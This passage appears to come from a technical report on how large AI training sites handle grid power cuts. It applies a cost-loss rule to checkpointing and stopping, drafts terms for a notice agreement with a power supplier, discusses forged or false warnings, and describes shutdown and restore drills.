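A smelter can lose power without notice and suffer little harm if the power returns within about two hours. A training run needs time to save its work before the power goes off, but can then stay off for a week without harm. A smelter's contract therefore has to limit the length of a cut, while a training site's has to guarantee a minimum warning.

The costs are also structured differently. The table assumes a run on 100,000 GPUs that saves all its progress before it stops and takes 10 minutes to restart, with lost computing time valued at $5 per GPU-hour.

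| Time without power | Aluminium potline | Time the run loses | Cost to the run | Share spent restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Usually manageable | 20 minutes | $167,000 | 50% |
| 1 hour | Usually manageable | 70 minutes | $583,000 | 14% |
| 8 hours | High risk of frozen pots | 8 hours 10 minutes | $4.1 million | 2% |

Ten minutes is an optimistic estimate for restarting a run after a site has shut down completely. If the restart took three hours, a one-hour power cut would delay the run by four hours. Short, frequent interruptions suit a smelter but are about the worst kind for a training run, which would do better with a few long ones.

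The larger difference is financial. Electricity is one of a smelter's biggest costs, so a cheaper supply can make up for a good deal of lost metal. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, the training run in the table draws 200 MW, so stopping for an hour saves $20,000 of electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour. The lost computing time is worth 29 times as much. To break even, the operator would need about $2,800 more for every megawatt-hour it gave up. Rental prices may overstate the loss for a laboratory that owns its GPUs and can finish a little later, but not by enough to close this gap. In Texas and under PJM's proposals, training sites have instead agreed to interruptions in return for an earlier connection to the grid.

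Smelters can also use more power than normal when there is a surplus, which a busy training site cannot do because its GPUs already run at full power. However, GPUs handle reductions better. By the earlier estimate, a run that gives up a quarter of its power keeps 86% of its speed, and lowering a chip's clock speed does not cause the kind of lasting trouble that reduced current can cause in a pot. A training site may well be better suited than a smelter to long, partial cuts like the one at Tiwai Point.

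New power arrangements for Australian smelters extend to between 2035 and 2055, according to the Australian Aluminium Council, and the company that signs will run the same pots for much of that time. A training run lasts weeks or months, and the site's owner may sign the power contract before the tenant has designed the model. In that case, the tenant has to work with a notice period it did not negotiate.

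## Deciding when to act on a warning and writing the notice agreement

Many warnings are not followed by a shock. A storm may change course, or a grid alert may end without an order to cut power. Whether to stop a run depends on how likely the shock is, how much computing time an unnecessary stop would waste, and how much work would be lost if the shock arrived while the run was still going.

### The cost-loss rule

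Weather forecasters use a simple model of this choice, which the forecasting paper *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. Taking a precaution costs $C$ whether or not the bad event happens. If the event happens without the precaution, it causes a loss $L$.

| | Shock comes | No shock |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | $C$ | $C$ |
| Keep training | $L$ | 0 |

If the shock has probability $p$, continuing costs $pL$ on average and stopping costs $C$. Stopping is cheaper when

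$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Here $L$ includes only losses that stopping would prevent. The hours a site spends without power don't count, because the run loses them either way.

For a run on 100,000 GPUs, a precautionary stop that takes an hour, including the restart, costs $250,000 if each GPU-hour is valued at $2.50. That is half the rental price used earlier, since a laboratory that owns its GPUs may value their time less. If a crash would destroy 1.25 hours of unsaved work and take 2 hours to recover from, the run would lose 3.25 hours, worth $812,500, so the operator should stop if the chance of a shock is above 31%. The threshold is the same at $5 per GPU-hour because the price cancels out.

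| Change to the example | Cost of stopping | Loss avoided | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $812,500 | 31% |
| The stop and restart take 20 minutes | $83,000 | $812,500 | 10% |
| Recovery from a crash takes 4 hours | $250,000 | $1,312,500 | 19% |
| Every restart takes an hour longer, even after an orderly stop | $500,000 | $1,062,500 | 47% |
| The run already saves every 4 minutes | $250,000 | $508,000 | 49% |

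A slow restart can therefore raise or lower the threshold. If only crashes are slow to recover from, the operator should stop sooner. If every restart is slow, a needless stop also wastes more time, so the operator should wait for stronger evidence. The last row uses the interval that Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates would have been best for Llama 3.1, with each save taking 2.5 seconds.

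Almost any credible warning justifies saving a checkpoint, though stopping the run requires a fairly strong one. A 12-second blocking save costs $833 and protects $312,500 of unsaved work, so it is worth doing if the chance of a shock is above about 0.3%.

After a warning arrives, the operator can wait to decide whether to stop until the time left is only just longer than the stop time, because a forecast usually improves as the event approaches. The rule doesn't apply to a binding order, where the penalty for disobeying usually outweighs any saving.

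### Judging a source of warnings

The operator needs an estimate of $p$, and the best evidence is usually a record of earlier warnings from the same source. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the cost of following a warning system as $C$ for every warning, true or false, plus $L$ for every missed event. Suppose a site receives 20 warnings in a year. Five are followed by a shock, and two more shocks come without warning.

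| Policy | Cost over the year |
|---|---|
| Stop for an hour at every warning | $6.6 million |
| Ignore every warning | $5.7 million |
| Save at every warning and keep training | $4.1 million |
| Stop for 20 minutes at every warning | $3.3 million |

Only a quarter of these warnings were correct, which is below the 31% threshold, so hour-long stops waste more than they save. The same warnings become worth acting on when the response is less disruptive.

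These figures are averages, and a run that lasts three months may get only two or three serious warnings. Its owner may reasonably accept a slightly higher average loss to avoid a very bad outcome. Stephenson (2025) derives formulas for both the average and the variance of the total loss.

The timing of the last save matters too. Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013), in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, apply the same reasoning to supercomputers. They prove that a computer should save on a warning only if the time since its last checkpoint exceeds

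$$\frac{C_p}{q}$$

where $C_p$ is the time the save takes and $q$ is the share of warnings that prove correct. At earlier points in the interval it should always ignore the warning, and at later ones it should always save. If a quarter of warnings are correct, a 12-second save is worth making once 48 seconds have passed, and a 20-minute save only after 80 minutes. Aupy and colleagues count a warning that arrives too late for a save as no warning at all.

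Good predictions allow less frequent routine saves. If warnings catch three-quarters of all faults, the best interval between saves roughly doubles. Lengthening the interval would be a bad choice for a training run, though, because power and weather warnings don't predict the hardware failures that cause most of its interruptions.

Some alarms come so late that only a preset response makes sense. Meta's *Power loss siren* (2021) describes racks whose batteries last 90 seconds. When the input power fails, the rack's network switch alerts every server at least 45 seconds before shutdown, and each server runs a preset action. In the earlier 5,000-GPU example, each server could write its 38 GB share to its own disk in those 45 seconds at 0.85 GB per second, and the run could resume after power returned with almost nothing lost.

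### A model notice agreement

Power companies already sell interruptible service, but often without the terms that a training run needs. In 2025 PJM proposed a service in which some new data centres would have had to accept having their power cut first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Standby, or Stand Firm?* recounts how the large technology companies resisted and PJM dropped the compulsory part by October. The essay argues that flexible service can be a good bargain if the contract limits the hours of interruption, sets the notice period, publishes the order of cuts and provides for verification. Without a limit on hours, a developer can't plan its work and may not build at all.

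The draft below is for a large training site and its power supplier. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Warning stages | The supplier sends a watch, a warning, an order and an all-clear, and cancels any message that no longer applies. |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours for a watch where forecasts allow, 60 minutes for a warning, and 30 minutes for an order, counted from when the developer's system receives it. |
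| Size and duration | Every message includes the megawatts to cut, the start, the expected end and the permitted ramp. Orders total at most 50 hours a year. |
| Authentication | The supplier signs each message digitally and sends it over two independent channels. The developer may ignore an unsigned order without penalty. |
| Authority to stop | The developer names a person on duty and a software system, and either can stop the run without further approval. |
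| Compensation | The supplier pays a fixed sum per megawatt-hour cut, and an extra sum if an order comes late. The developer pays if it misses a deadline after full notice. |
| Priority among jobs | The supplier orders a number of megawatts, and the developer chooses which jobs to stop. |
| All-clear | The supplier confirms how much power is available and how fast the site may take it. It sends no new order for two hours except in an emergency. |

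The stages let the developer make a small response to a weak warning and a larger one to a firm order. ERCOT's three messages already work this way. The draft adds a cancellation, which PG&E's messages also include. A supplier may worry that customers will blame it for watches that are never followed by an order. The contract can state that a watch obliges neither side to act.

Minimum notice will be the hardest clause to agree, since a generator can fail without warning and no supplier can promise 30 minutes in every emergency. Some suppliers accept no responsibility for giving notice. The terms of OPPD, a public utility in Nebraska, exclude liability for "any failure to provide notice" of a curtailment. A workable compromise lets the supplier give less notice in a declared emergency and, when it does, waives the developer's penalties for a late or rough stop. The notice period should start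 when the developer receives the warning, because an intermediary may delay it. Under the *PowerFlex Agreement* for interruptible power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, the data company, the local distributor and TVA all sign the same contract. A developer that rents its building should sign too.

If an order states the size of the cut, the developer may be able to slow the run instead of stopping it. The expected duration helps it decide whether to move work elsewhere. Suppliers do estimate duration, though they will answer that nobody knows how long an emergency will last. Santee Cooper's *Reserve Margin Study* (2023), from a South Carolina utility, modelled 393 MW of interruptible load. It expected to call on these customers for less than an hour a year on average, and for 22 hours in the worst weather it simulated, at about three hours per call. A 50-hour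 cap would have covered even that case. Actual contracts can allow more hours. Dominion Energy's *Curtailment Notices* allows up to 19 requests in summer and 13 in winter, within fixed hours, which would total about 198 hours if every request lasted for its whole window. The technology companies in the PJM dispute proposed a product with 24 to 100 hours of interruption.

A site has to be able to shut down within the notice period without exceeding its permitted ramp rate. According to Climate Solutions Law (2026), the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) limits its large new customers to changes in power draw of 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a site the size of Microsoft's in Atlanta would need 32 minutes to shut down, so it couldn't obey a 30-minute order without breaking the limit.

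Authentication protects both sides, since a false order could make a site drop its load at the worst moment. A supplier with hundreds of customers may not want a special authentication system for one of them. The developer could offer to pay for it, and a signed message plus a call to a listed control-room number is a simple method. A public web page isn't enough, and Dominion warns customers that its page is not the main way it sends notices.

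The authority clause exists because a stop can stall while people look for someone to approve it. Suppliers tend to prefer a switch they control, and SPP's rules require large sites to let the transmission operator disconnect them remotely. The developer can accept a remote switch if the contract limits its use to a missed deadline or a declared emergency and requires a signal to the site first.

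Compensation won't cover the developer's loss, since the lost computing time is worth many times the electricity saved. The extra payment for late notice matters more because it gives the supplier a reason to send messages promptly. That payment could reasonably be based on the average loss of unsaved work, which is about $69,000 for a run that saves every 33 minutes. If the supplier refuses to pay, waiving penalties is the next best remedy.

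The developer should choose which jobs to stop because only it knows which run saved a checkpoint most recently. The supplier needs to know that power use will actually fall, so the developer can group its jobs by electrical feeder. The supplier can then check each reduction on a meter and disconnect the feeder if necessary. The developer should also ask where it stands in the supplier's order of cuts.

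The all-clear prevents a training run from restarting just before a second power cut. The draft makes an exception for emergencies because the supplier can't rule out another one. The supplier will also want large sites to increase their power use gradually, which adds little delay to a training run because restarting takes several minutes anyway.

These contracts can outlast many models. Utility Dive reports that federal regulators approved SPP's conditional service, which lets a large customer connect for up to seven years while it waits for firm supply. A developer with such a contract needs the right to renegotiate the notice terms when a larger model's training run takes longer to stop.

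A contract with a cloud provider needs the same clauses, written for servers instead of megawatts, and a promise that the developer can still read its checkpoints after the provider takes the machines back. The provider will object that a long notice period reduces the value of capacity it could sell to someone else. The developer can offer to pay more for long notice on the whole cluster and accept the normal two minutes on a few spare machines.

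### Forged warnings and repeated false alarms

A forged stop order takes an attacker very little effort, but it could waste $250,000 of computing in an hour, and it could disturb the grid if it reached several large sites at once. The stop software should therefore let an unsigned message trigger a save but never a stop. It should also limit these saves to one every 10 minutes, so that a flood of fake messages slows training by no more than 2%.

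The penalties in a contract can make forgery easier. PJM's proposed 120-day suspension would idle $720 million worth of computing on 100,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Under the cost-loss rule, a developer facing that loss should stop for an hour even if the chance that the order is real is only 1 in 2,900. It would have to obey nearly every forged order, so the draft lets it ignore unsigned ones.

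A valid signature doesn't prove that a warning is real and current, because someone could steal the key or resend an old message. Each message needs a time and a serial number, and the operator should phone the control room while the first save is running. If nobody answers, the operator should obey a signed order. The all-clear needs the same protection, since a forged one could restart a site while the grid is still short of power.

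False alarms do damage more slowly, as people stop responding. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate $r$ to the cost-loss model, the probability that someone acts on a warning. The expected cost of a warning is then

$$rC + (1-r)\,pL$$

In the main example, with a 50% chance of a shock, a warning costs $250,000 on average if the operator always acts, $328,000 if the operator acts half the time, and $406,000 if the operator never acts. Software would act on every warning, including false alarms.

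Roulston and Smith point out that even perfect probability forecasts would produce some false alarms. If a source is right 40% of the time, an operator with a 31% threshold should stop each time it gives a warning, although most of those stops will turn out to be unnecessary. One false alarm is therefore poor evidence against a source. Ten in a row are better evidence, because a source that was right 31% of the time would produce such a run only about 2.5% of the time. At that point the operator should reduce the response from a stop to a save and ask the supplier what has changed, but keep the alarm on, because switching it off would bring almost no further savings.

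### What published drills have found

Meta has the most relevant experience with shutting down whole sites. In the winter of 2022, one of its European data centres faced weeks in which the grid operator might ask it to cut 50% to 100% of its load. Meta (2023) says it had never shut down a working region, a group of five or six buildings that use up to 150 MW. It therefore created a drill called Power Storm, in which staff move user traffic away, shut down every server in an orderly way, then bring the region back. In the first version, the software managing the shutdown responded to its own shutdown signal and stopped early, which left other services running with nothing to shut them down.

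The company now also runs drills without notice, cutting power to an entire region at once with no preparation (Meta, 2026). Engineers first tested this on regions not yet in use, copies of production regions and the smallest live regions, then switched off large regions with AI workloads. They decided beforehand that lost stored data, permanent damage to the building or lasting effects elsewhere would be unacceptable, but that brief service errors and a limited number of failed racks would be acceptable. They also warn that too much protection can cause false alarms in normal operation. Meta doesn't publish the recovery times or describe what happened to any training job.

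Drills inside a training run are better measured. In a run on 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately killed one of the 12 groups. They expected the others to resume after about a minute and a half, but it took three minutes. A system meant to smooth the site's power and a software bug had each added 45 seconds. A planned stop would use the same power-smoothing equipment. They ran this drill only once at full scale. For cheaper rehearsals, they built a simulation that runs on ordinary processors. One test in it revealed a 9-second delay in agreeing which groups were healthy. They cut the delay to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later matched that figure.

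PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* reports a much harsher test on 300 GPUs. Researchers stopped a group of ten GPUs every minute, about 1,100 times, and training still ran at 81% efficiency. With a failure every 15 seconds on average, efficiency fell to 13%, but the run always recovered. The run had no checkpoints because restarted groups copied the model from healthy ones. After a site-wide power cut, there would be no healthy groups to copy from.

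*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that earlier studies model how faults spread within a single area, such as the network or storage. A power order affects all of these areas at once. None of these drills covers the whole sequence for a large training run, from a supplier's message to the save, shutdown and tested restart.

### A drill for the whole stop

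The engineers on duty shouldn't know the date of the drill, but the grid operator should, because electricity demand will actually fall. One drill leader with the authority to call off the drill should also know the date. The supplier sends a signed order through the normal channels, and the leader records the time of each step.

| Interval to record | Pass criterion for a 30-minute order |
|---|---|
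| Message sent to message received | Under 1 minute on both channels |
| Message received to decision | Under 4 minutes, by the person on duty or the software alone |
| Decision to complete checkpoint | Under 10 minutes, with every server writing |
| Complete checkpoint to target power | Before the deadline and within the ramp limit |
| All-clear to first new training step | Within the planned restart time |
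| First new step to normal speed | Within an hour, with a list of servers that failed to return |

Someone should investigate any interval that is much longer than planned, even if the whole stop meets the deadline. Hidden delays often come from default settings. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that regular checks found network, GPU and server faults in 2 to 60 seconds, while most of them would otherwise have gone unnoticed until a default timeout of about 10 minutes. Waiting for that timeout during the final save would use up a third of the notice. The list of failed servers is useful because a few machines often cause most of the problems. On Lablup's cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times staff or software excluded a server from a job.

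A drill is complete only when the team has restored the checkpoint on machines that didn't write it. Holding a 24 TB state takes at least 125 GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, and more in practice. The team should confirm the step number and the position in the data, run 100 steps, and compare the error with the original run's error on the same data. Small differences are normal because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. Salpekar and colleagues remove that variation with a deterministic mode, which they use to find faulty servers. A restore test could use the same mode on a smaller model. The restore fails if the error jumps, the run repeats or skips data, or anyone has to repair a file by hand.

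A separate drill should test a power loss without notice. The team cuts power to a few racks, then to a whole hall, and checks that the run resumes from its last complete checkpoint. The drill leader should choose the time at random, including times when a checkpoint is being saved. Later drills can add a forged order, a dead phone line or a second failure during the restart.

A one-hour full drill on 100,000 GPUs costs $250,000. In the example year with five announced shocks, a stop procedure that had broken without anyone noticing would expose the run to about $4.1 million in avoidable losses, so one drill a year is worth the cost. The cheapest time for it is just before a long run begins, when there is no work to lose. During the run, the team can rehearse every step up to the completed checkpoint for the cost of one save. It can also repeat the full drill after any major change to the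 storage or scheduling software.

There will always be a reason to postpone a drill. Data Center Knowledge (2016) quotes Jay Parikh, who then ran Facebook's infrastructure, on why the company held drills even during product launches. He said nobody knew how an application would behave if a data centre failed during a launch, and "there's only one way to find out". A laboratory can reasonably refuse to stop a run in its last days, but it should then reschedule the drill for a fixed date instead of cancelling it.
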